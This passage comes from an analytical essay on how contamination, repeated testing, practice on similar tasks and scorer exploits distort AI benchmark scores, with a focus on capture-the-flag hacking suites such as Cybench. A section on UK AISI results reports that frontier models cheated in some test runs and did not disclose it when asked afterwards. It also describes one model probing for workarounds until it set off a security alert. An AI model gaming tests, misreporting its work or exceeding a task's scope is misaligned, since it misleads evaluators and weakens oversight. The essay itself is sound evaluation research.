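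It would help if developers disclosed that they had trained a model on exercises similar to the test, but readers would also need to know how much that training raised the score and how much of the gain also appeared on tasks unlike those in the suite. A developer can measure both by testing the model before and after that training.

### When score and threat rise together

So far, the extra point has been pure suite-specific skill. Training often builds real ability too. Suppose a share *t* of the point that training adds is threat-relevant ability and the rest is suite-specific. With both variances at 1, the expected ability of a model that scores 2 is

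0.5 + *t*

The answer is 0.5 if none of the gain transfers and 1.5 if all of it does. If exactly half transfers, the answer is 1.0, the same as for an untrained model with that score, so ignoring the training would happen to give the right result. The claim that rising scores reflect narrow skill amounts to saying that *t* is close to zero. The value of *t* has to be estimated from evidence about the particular test suite and training, because Goodhart's law doesn't determine it.

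In some cases the test task is almost the same as the threat, so training on it does little to separate the score from the danger. A typing test remains a good measure of typing speed however hard typists practise for it. Likewise, if the test is to write a working exploit for current, widely used software, a model trained until it can do so has acquired the dangerous skill itself. Developers have commercial reasons to train on such tasks, since companies will pay for help finding flaws in their own software. The test may still omit things that matter in a real attack, such as defenders who notice the intruder, but a better score still means a more dangerous model.

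How far extreme scores can be trusted also depends on how often extreme amounts of suite-specific skill occur. In the small model, each extra point of score implies the same increase in ability. With both variances at 1 and no training shift, a score of 4 implies an ability of 2, and a score of 6 implies 3. This holds because ability and suite-specific skill both follow bell curves, which make extreme values very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often the discrepancy is very large. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a favourable case, in which the goal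 has a heavier tail than the discrepancy and optimizing the measure remains useful.

For a dangerous-capability suite, the "goal" in these theorems is the threat-relevant ability the testers want to measure. A leaked answer key would produce a heavy tail in the discrepancy between score and ability, because a few models would have enormous suite-specific skill. A nearly perfect score might then reflect the leak more than ability. In the strong form, the highest scorers would on average be less able than models that scored somewhat lower. The theorems aren't enough to interpret a particular score, because they take the distribution of suite-specific skill as given, and outsiders can't see that distribution.

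A high score that may come from contamination or optimization is weaker evidence of an ability, but it is not evidence that the ability is missing. Similarly, a student who cheated in an exam might have been able to pass it honestly, and nobody can tell from the exam paper whether they could have. Some writers nevertheless take Goodhart's law as a reason to dismiss high scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that benchmarks provide no good evidence of general intelligence in machines, citing contamination, faulty tests and strategic optimization. It acknowledges that contamination can seldom be ruled out but doesn't explain every high score.

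### Evidence that separates the cases

The easiest check is to write new items of the same kind. A model that memorized the old items, or whose developer tuned it through repeated testing on them, should do worse on the new ones. But the new items must be equally hard. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro draws partly on code that isn't public, so contamination may explain some of the difference. But Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also longer and harder by design, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap is due to each. Testing both sets on people, or on models that can't have seen either, would help separate the effects of contamination and difficulty.

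Testers can't use fresh items to detect a skill that works on every item of that kind. A model that has learned the conventions of capture-the-flag challenges will do just as well on new ones. To detect such a skill, testers need to run old and new models on both the original suite and another task format that draws on the same ability, such as a simulated network where nobody has planted a route to a hidden string. If average scores rose by 1.0 on the original suite and by 0.6 on the other format, in comparable units, then about 0.6 of the 1.0 gain came from ability. This estimate of *t* assumes that nobody trained toward the second format and that no trick works on both. Training on the second format invalidates the comparison, which is a good reason to keep some formats out of development.

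Even success in several test formats doesn't establish that a model would help anyone cause harm. The most direct evidence comes from outcomes, such as whether people accomplish more with the model's help in a controlled trial, or whether the model finds and exploits flaws in software that people actually use. Outcomes take longer to collect and can also mislead. A capable model may cause no recorded harm because its safeguards worked, or because nobody with access wanted to cause any.

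### What builders of safety tests say

Someone has to keep producing the fresh items and new formats. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks about how they use and maintain their tests. The interviews lasted about an hour each and ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The researchers then used reflexive thematic analysis to code the transcripts for recurring themes.

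None of the five interviewees listed dangerous capabilities as a focus. They worked on evaluation methods, mental health, bias and toxicity, human well-being, and pluralism. The researchers had recruited people who measure a model's propensity for unsafe behaviour, such as producing hate speech, which differs from measuring whether it could carry out a cyberattack. The interviews are more useful as evidence about why published tests go stale.

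The researchers wanted to discuss how the meaning of concepts such as "harm" changes over time, and deliberately left contamination out of their questions. But the interviewees brought up more immediate worries, including leakage. One said that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. Another cited Goodhart's law as a reason that benchmarks lose their usefulness, and three called saturation a common reason for retiring a benchmark.

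Yet only the interviewee who sets expiry dates updates his benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They generally blamed cost and a lack of incentive. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it, and another said the new data he would need was hard to get. The interviewees also said that one intended use of safety benchmarks is "hill-climbing", in which developers repeatedly change a model to improve its score. A benchmark that is used this way and never updated is highly exposed to Goodhart's law.

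The industry interviewees said their safety evaluations rely on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks, and that they continually revise these methods. That should make the evaluations harder to overfit, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't check. One interviewee suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity, and another worried that such benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

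The study interviewed only five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so it can't show how common neglect is. Some causes of neglect also don't apply to dangerous-capability suites. SecureBio, for instance, knew that Anthropic was using its virology tasks, so it had the feedback that some interviewees lacked. But replacing those tasks still takes specialists' time, and each replacement starts becoming outdated as soon as a developer trains toward it.

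## How leaked answers, repeated testing and similar training inflate scores

A test score can overstate a model's ability in at least four ways. Test items or their solutions can get into the model's training data (contamination). A developer can keep choosing whatever scores best on the same items (adaptive overfitting). A developer can also train the model on exercises of the same kind as the test. And the model can exploit the scorer to get points without doing the task. Each of these needs its own check, because new test items reliably reveal only the first two.

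### Leaked answers

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Developers train models on text gathered in bulk from the web, where people post benchmark questions and write-ups of solutions to capture-the-flag challenges. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and testers give it 40 of them. If its training data contained the solutions to 10 and it remembers them all, it will solve those 10 and about half of the other 30. Its score will be about 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. On 40 new tasks, it would score about 50%.

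Test material can leak into training data without being copied exactly. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether AI agents take them, reviews how test information reaches a model. A filter that looks for matching text can miss paraphrased questions, training datasets derived from a benchmark, and training examples that are nearly identical to test items because both come from the same source.

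Developers can search their own data for all of these. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared all 1,535 of the researchers' training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. It used the full text of each problem but left out the reference answers, so it could miss a leaked solution that didn't repeat the question. Such a search also covers only the tasks that researchers add themselves, not the web text the underlying model learned from earlier.

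Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can write new test items or check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of the old ones. For exploit-writing tests, an easier check is to compare the model's scores on software flaws published before its training with its scores on flaws published after.

### Repeated testing

A developer can also inflate a score without training the model on the test items, by repeatedly changing the model, retesting it, and keeping the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will have raised it only by luck. After enough rounds, the model does better on these items than on others of the same kind.

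Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many questions researchers can put to one set of data before the answers become unreliable. Here, each question is "what does this model score on the test?" The answer depends on whether the researchers fix their questions in advance or choose them in the light of earlier answers. For *k* questions and *n* test items, the worst-case error grows roughly like this:

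questions fixed in advance: √(log *k* ÷ *n*)

questions chosen after seeing earlier scores: √(*k* ÷ *n*)

The second line assumes that the researchers see the exact score every time. Both lines leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error grows but not how large it is. Going from 10 questions to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 if the questions are fixed in advance, and by 10 in the worst adaptive case.

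An artificial example shows how adaptive choice does so much more damage. Suppose 100 "models" guess at random on 40 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest will get about 70% right. Someone who sees all 100 scores can do better by first reversing every answer from the models that scored below 50%, which leaves nearly all of the models slightly better than chance on these questions. They then take the majority answer to each question. Those answers will be right on about 90% of the 40 questions, but the same method will be right only half the time on new questions.

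A developer can't do this with hacking tasks, since reversing a failed break-in doesn't produce a successful one. Picking the best of a model's many snapshots, also called checkpoints, is a milder and more realistic case. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks and every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 percentage points

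The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. So if 100 checkpoints were equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 70%. A developer that reported this figure as the model's ability would overstate it by 20 points.

Real checkpoints aren't independent. Two checkpoints from the same training run mostly solve and fail the same tasks, so a test suite that happens to favor one also favors the other. Picking the best checkpoint inflates the score only through differences in luck, which are small between closely related checkpoints.

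Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. On the invented 40-task suite, unrelated checkpoints would get the same result on half the tasks, while checkpoints about as correlated as these classifiers would get the same result on about 80%.

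| Checkpoints tried | Best score, 40 tasks, independent | Best score, 40 tasks, same result on 80% of tasks | Best score, 10,000 tasks, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 58% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 70% | 63% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 66% | 51.6% |

All of these checkpoints have a true pass rate of 50%. Similarity between the checkpoints removes much of the inflation, and a large test removes almost all of it. But similarity doesn't remove the luck they share, so if the 40 tasks happen to suit the whole family, every score will be too high.

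By the same arithmetic, a developer that wanted a reassuring result on a dangerous-capability suite could report the lowest-scoring of 100 independent checkpoints. That checkpoint would score about 30%, even though it had the same ability as the rest. So readers need to know how many versions a developer tested and how it chose the one it reported. Researchers often leave out even the standard error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

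### Why reused tests held up better than feared

In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, as clear evidence that reusing a test leads to overfitting. Later researchers checked this on Kaggle and elsewhere and found much less overfitting than is possible in the worst case. Their studies are dated, since they tested image classifiers, competition entries and language models from 2024 or earlier, but they remain the best direct evidence on how much harm reuse does.

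Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They took pictures from the same sources, followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them, and tested both old and new models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model in the study dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

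The ranking of the models hardly changed despite these drops. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but most of the others stayed about where they were. Newer models also lost less than older ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If repeated testing had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their builders had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

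Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison. The organizers of each competition split its test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. Where the split is random, the two parts are equally hard, so a public score higher than the private one suggests overfitting or luck.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries. Even among the best entries, the gap that overfitting might explain was typically under one percentage point. They chose not to study changes in rank, because entries with almost equal scores swap places by chance. But they concluded that overfitting had not changed which entries were among the best in the most popular competitions scored by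 accuracy.

Five of the competitions scored by accuracy were exceptions, with much larger gaps than the rest. One had split its data non-randomly. The other four had test sets that were very small, or small in effect. One had only 90 items in its public part, and another had about 4,000 items from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting, which is 250 times the size of a 40-task suite.

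The third study tested language models. Contamination and repeated testing can both inflate their scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a popular test of primary-school mathematics. They took unusual care to make the two sets equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

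Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The most advanced models showed little or no drop. The more predictable the GSM8k problems were to a model, the more its score tended to drop (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some models had memorized some of the problems. Because the drops were unequal, a model that lost 8% could fall behind one that had scored slightly lower on GSM8k but lost nothing. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

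A model with an inflated score could still have some of the ability being tested. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, yet it solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the best models showed little or no drop. Either their developers were more careful about training data, or the models had learned enough arithmetic not to need the leaked answers. They lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have kept leaked answers out of only that model's training data.

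In dangerous-capability suites, strong models probably also keep most of their score on new items, at least where the old items had become easy for them. The finding that repeated testing does little harm is much less certain to apply, because it comes mostly from tests with thousands of items. A suite with a few dozen tasks is more like the Kaggle exceptions than the typical competition. If a developer compares only closely related checkpoints, the inflation may be modest, but a few points could still push a model past a threshold such as Anthropic's 0.80.

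The owner of a test can also limit how much developers learn from it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a "reusable holdout", in which an algorithm compares an analyst's result on the training data with the result on hidden test data. The analyst learns only that the two agree or, if they differ, gets the test-data result with random noise added. This lets the analyst ask a great many questions without learning enough about the hidden items to overfit to them.

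The method needs plenty of hidden data. On a suite of 40 tasks, where scores already have a standard error of 8 points, the added noise would make scores too imprecise to tell testers much. A simpler remedy would be to hold back some tasks until development is over and use them only once. Each measurement would be noisier because it would use fewer tasks, but the final score would be free of this bias.

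### Training on the same kind of task

A developer can avoid every leaked item, test only once, and still raise the score by training on similar exercises, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. New items in the same format won't show that this training raised the score, just as new capture-the-flag challenges won't show the effect of practice on similar ones.

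Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than misconduct, but in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* they show that it can badly distort comparisons between models.

The researchers tested 56 "base" models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to act as assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers ran them on GSM8k and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it. Around that date, developers began to describe practices that made a model's early training more like the tests.

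Newer models might do better simply because developers spent more computing power on them, so the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

*C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

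The researchers couldn't undo the practice newer models had already had, so they gave every model the same extra practice. They fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before it took MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics exercises before GSM8k. Older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal, while newer ones improved much less. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

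| | Lead of newer models before equal practice | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8k | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Models trained with more computing power still did better after fine-tuning, so the practice didn't simply pull all models to the same level. The researchers also gave practice to some copies of the older models and not to others. The practised copies led by 8.6 and 22.3 points, much like the real newer models. When both groups then had the same further practice, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

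Another experiment separates the effect of practice with multiple-choice tests from that of contamination. Researchers usually score two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by which answer a model rates most likely as a continuation of the text, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format, but they had a large lead when the experimenters rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats, so it is much more likely that they had learned how to take multiple-choice tests.

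Later work found a similar pattern in reasoning tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models fine-tuned for reasoning led their base models by 27% on average. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to control for familiarity with the task, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model even beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Models that had learned from a stronger model's output still seemed to reason better after the adjustment, so familiarity explained much but not all of the improvement.

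These results support a limited version of the claim that rising scores reflect narrow skill. When one model beats another on a familiar kind of test, unequal practice may explain the whole difference. But the older models in the 2025 study needed only a modest amount of practice to do much better than their first scores suggested. If those tests had measured a dangerous capability, the low first scores would have been falsely reassuring, because an attacker able to fine-tune the models could have given them the same practice.

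Equal practice is therefore useful to safety testers as a form of elicitation, and it might also give them an earlier warning. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow: one model scores near chance, and the next larger one scores far above it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these jumps gradually disappear as models get more practice on the task. Scores start to rise in much smaller models, so testers can use those scores to predict how larger models will do.

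The method has drawbacks when used to test dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't freely fine-tune the most advanced closed models. If the task is to write working exploits, giving every model enough practice means teaching them all to write exploits. Equal practice also makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show what any of them could do outside the test.

### Points without the task

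A model can also exploit the way a test awards points. In a coding test, for example, it might pass the automatic checks without writing a program that works, and get the same credit as for a real solution. Unlike contamination or practice, this happens during the test, so the record of the run usually contains evidence of it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often models cheated in its own capture-the-flag tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each of the five models had 475 runs.

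| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Approximate number of runs out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

That is about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. The count includes failed attempts to cheat, so the headline of Constantin's article overstates the finding. But AISI used an AI system to look for the attempts and says that it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

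As far as AISI knows, the cheating has not inflated any score it has published, because its staff read the transcripts of its capability tests to check for it. Without that check, GPT-5.4's success rate could have been up to 14 points too high, if every attempt to cheat had succeeded in a run that the model would otherwise have failed. For Mythos Preview, the detected attempts could have added at most about 8 points. A comparison of the two models could therefore have favoured GPT-5.4 by up to 14 points or Mythos Preview by up to about 8. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

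Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Models' answers didn't consistently disclose the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did, which takes time they may not have just before a release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, so its staff don't have to read every one from scratch.

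AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. But more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to notice, so scores could become more inflated even if models don't try to cheat more often.

Correcting the score doesn't resolve the safety concern. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model kept looking for other ways to get the answer until it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems, though it did no damage. The model deserved no points for the task, but the run is relevant to anyone deciding how much access to give it.

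## Capture-the-flag challenges as a measure of hacking ability

AISI found models cheating in capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which come from contests that security students and professionals enter for practice and prizes. In each challenge, players reach a hidden string, called the flag, by exploiting a weakness that the organisers deliberately left.

A toy example needs only one line of text:

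`synt{erq_xvgr}`

Players know that every flag in the contest starts with "flag", so *s* must stand for *f*, *y* for *l*, *n* for *a* and *t* for *g*. Each letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Moving the other letters back 13 places gives `flag{red_kite}`. The player submits that string, and a program checks whether it matches the stored answer.

Serious challenges work the same way but take far more skill. In one from a Hong Kong contest, a login page asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The files given to players reveal the username and password, and a flaw in how the page compares codes lets them skip the last check. Other common categories are cryptography, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and exploitation (taking control of faulty software on a remote machine).

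The format suits AI testing because nobody has to judge the answers. Contests also provide a measure of difficulty that AI developers did not choose: the first solve time, or how long the fastest human team took. This measure is rough because the fastest team in a large contest is far from typical of security workers. Anthropic grades its own challenges by how long one person would need, from under 1.5 hours for easy ones to over four hours for hard ones, and calls these estimates very rough.

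CTFs were also attractive as a way to rule out danger. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said a model probably needs to succeed consistently at exploitation challenges before it can help meaningfully with cyber operations, because real systems usually run more complex software and resist repeated attempts.

Two public test sets, InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF, use high-school and university challenges respectively, while private sets from OpenAI and AISI also include professional-level tasks. Models fail differently at different levels. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), an AI agent called CTFAgent gave up in 1 of its 28 failures on InterCode-CTF, but in 67 of 182 on a subset of NYU CTF.

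### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the best-known set of professional-level challenges, is public and contains 40 tasks from four competitions. The first team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. The model gets a machine with standard hacking tools, then types commands and reads the output until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. The researchers wrote a working solution for every task, so a perfect score should be attainable, which isn't true of every benchmark.

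Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. Without hints, the best ones solved only tasks that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken 136 times as long, so the test seemed able to measure much stronger models. Zhang and colleagues intended it to stay relevant for years, but Anthropic declared it saturated 18 months later.

The usual Cybench score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@30 counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts works, so a task that a model solves once in 30 attempts counts fully under pass@30 but adds almost nothing to pass@1. The website AI World lists a score of 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but this figure is second-hand and may not be comparable with later ones. The scores below come from three of Anthropic's system cards.

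| Model | November 2025 card (39 tasks) | February 2026 card (37 tasks) | April 2026 card (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 1.00 |

The April card gives Mythos Preview's result in its text and the older models' results in a bar chart. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card, reads the chart's values as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.00.

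Opus 4.5's score ranged over ten points even though the model stayed the same. Anthropic left out a different number of tasks each time, citing technical constraints and, in the earlier cards, a lack of time. In 2026 it also found that its grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong. The change of tasks probably explains only part of the rise in Opus 4.6's score. If the 35 tasks were all among the earlier 37, dropping the two it did worst on could have raised its score from 0.93 to about 0.98 at most, and the rest of the rise must have come from corrected grading or new runs.

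Such errors are especially harmful in a safety test because a grader that rejects working solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, which could hide a danger. The corrected scores also show that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale before Mythos Preview was public. Anthropic had already called the test saturated in the February card, with an uncorrected score of 0.93.

By April, Anthropic considered Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most advanced models. Anthropic had run 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Mythos Preview had solved all of them in each of ten attempts.

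Harder CTF challenges remained useful only a little longer. Anthropic had commissioned its own, meant to be much more difficult than public ones and closer to real attacks. Some require a model to work across several machines on a network, and in November 2025 Opus 4.5 became the first Claude model to solve one of these without help. In February 2026, given 30 attempts at each, Opus 4.6 solved all five network challenges that Anthropic reported. It still failed two of seven exploitation challenges and two of 18 cryptography challenges. Two months later, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests, and Anthropic was considering whether to keep reporting them.

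### AISI's four levels

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges by the skill they demand: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

This usefully confirms the trend on Cybench, because a different organisation wrote and graded the tasks. AISI also didn't publish its early challenge set, which makes leaked answers less likely. Mythos Preview scored 73% at the expert level, so those tasks could still show that another model was better, which Cybench could not.

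The score also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the AI Security Institute allows. On the practitioner and expert levels, each attempt could use up to 50 million, 20 times the limit on the easier levels. The institute expects results on its evaluations to keep improving with larger budgets. An attacker who spends more may therefore be able to solve some of the 27% that Mythos Preview failed.

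### Published solutions

Players and organisers post write-ups of the solutions after a contest, so CTFs are especially prone to contamination.

Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks to reduce this risk. Nearly half of the Cybench challenges appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the models they tested. That protected the 2024 results but not later ones. Opus 4.6's training data includes public web pages dated up to May 2025, nine months after the researchers published the tasks. Anthropic may have filtered out write-ups of the challenges, but the dates no longer give any assurance that the model wasn't trained on them.

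*AICrypto* (2025) looked directly for the effect of published solutions. Of its 150 cryptography challenges, 85 have official solutions on the web and 65 do not. All 17 model configurations did worse on the 85 with solutions, the opposite of what one might expect if they were remembering them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions and 68% of those without. The combined rates for all 17 were 27% and 42%. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek-V3, which solved nine in each group. The paper gives its rate as 10.59% for both, but nine out of 65 is 13.8%.

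The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores. Access to a solution is unlikely to make a challenge harder, so the 85 challenges with official write-ups were probably more difficult to begin with, perhaps because organisers take more trouble to explain hard problems. The comparison can't rule out that models would have solved only 20% of them without the write-ups, which would mean that memory added seven percentage points. Players also post unofficial solutions, so solutions to some of the other 65 may have leaked too. The study does show that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, usually failed to solve challenges even when the official solutions were online.

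A better comparison would first match the two groups on how many human teams solved each challenge. *AICrypto* includes contest scoreboards for 100 of its tasks, so a partial comparison of this kind should be possible.

### Contests with no published answers

Contamination can't affect a live contest in the same way, because the challenges are new and the organisers haven't released solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) describes a system that turns live contests into a benchmark. The system enters several AI agents through one competition account to minimise disruption to the contest, and tracks each agent's progress separately.

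Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Two were exercises in defending a network. The other five show a wide gap between easy and hard events:

| Contest | Challenges solved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, for high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 teams |
| Airbnb, for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 teams |
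| PlaidCTF | 0 | about 70% of teams also solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier | 0 | – |

In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days, so the extra time helped little. Its result in the Hack The Box contest slightly understates its ability, because speed counted towards the ranking and the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

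These results are old by the standards of the field, but they show that memory can't account for all of Claude's skill, because it could solve many challenges that nobody had yet explained online. They also show how misleading an easy test can be. Claude placed in the top 3% on PicoCTF but showed no ability on PlaidCTF, so a developer that had looked at only one of them would have misjudged the model.

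By November 2025, AI-assisted teams were doing much better. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the Hack The Box platform, gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams running AI agents under human supervision. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Three of the hardest challenges were not solved by any AI team.

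The 3.2 figure is a poor measure of what AI adds. People who set up an AI agent are probably more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, since anyone can register for a contest and give up after an hour. The smaller gap among the best teams is consistent with this difference in skill or commitment, but it may also mean that AI helps experts less. NeuroGrid did not assign AI to teams at random, so we can't tell these explanations apart from its results.

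NeuroGrid is fairly reassuring evidence that Cybench scores did not come mostly from memorized write-ups. If they had, one would expect AI teams to do far worse on NeuroGrid's new, professional-grade challenges. The best AI team scored 32 out of 36 (89%), and Opus 4.5, which came out the same month, scored between 79% and 89% on Cybench. The comparison is loose because the NeuroGrid figure is the best of 120 supervised teams, while the Cybench figure is a single model's average.

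In results from 2026, the best people still outperform AI on the hardest problems. An AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the Codegate finals in Seoul in July, according to a Korean news report (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists kinds of challenge that the best agents still struggle with in live play, including new mathematical cryptography, unusual program logic written for one challenge, and race conditions (flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations). These kinds are also the hardest in published benchmarks.

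Live contests may soon stop being a clean check, because the human baseline is changing. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 15 teams completed every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. Half of all solves came within 13.8 hours, down from 26 hours in 2024. The challenges and entrants also changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to AI. But first solve times from such an event are no longer purely human, so a test built from 2026 contests could rate a challenge as easy because an AI agent solved it quickly.

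### What a flag leaves out

Even live contests can't show how much of a model's skill would be useful in a real attack, because new CTFs leave out the same things as old ones.

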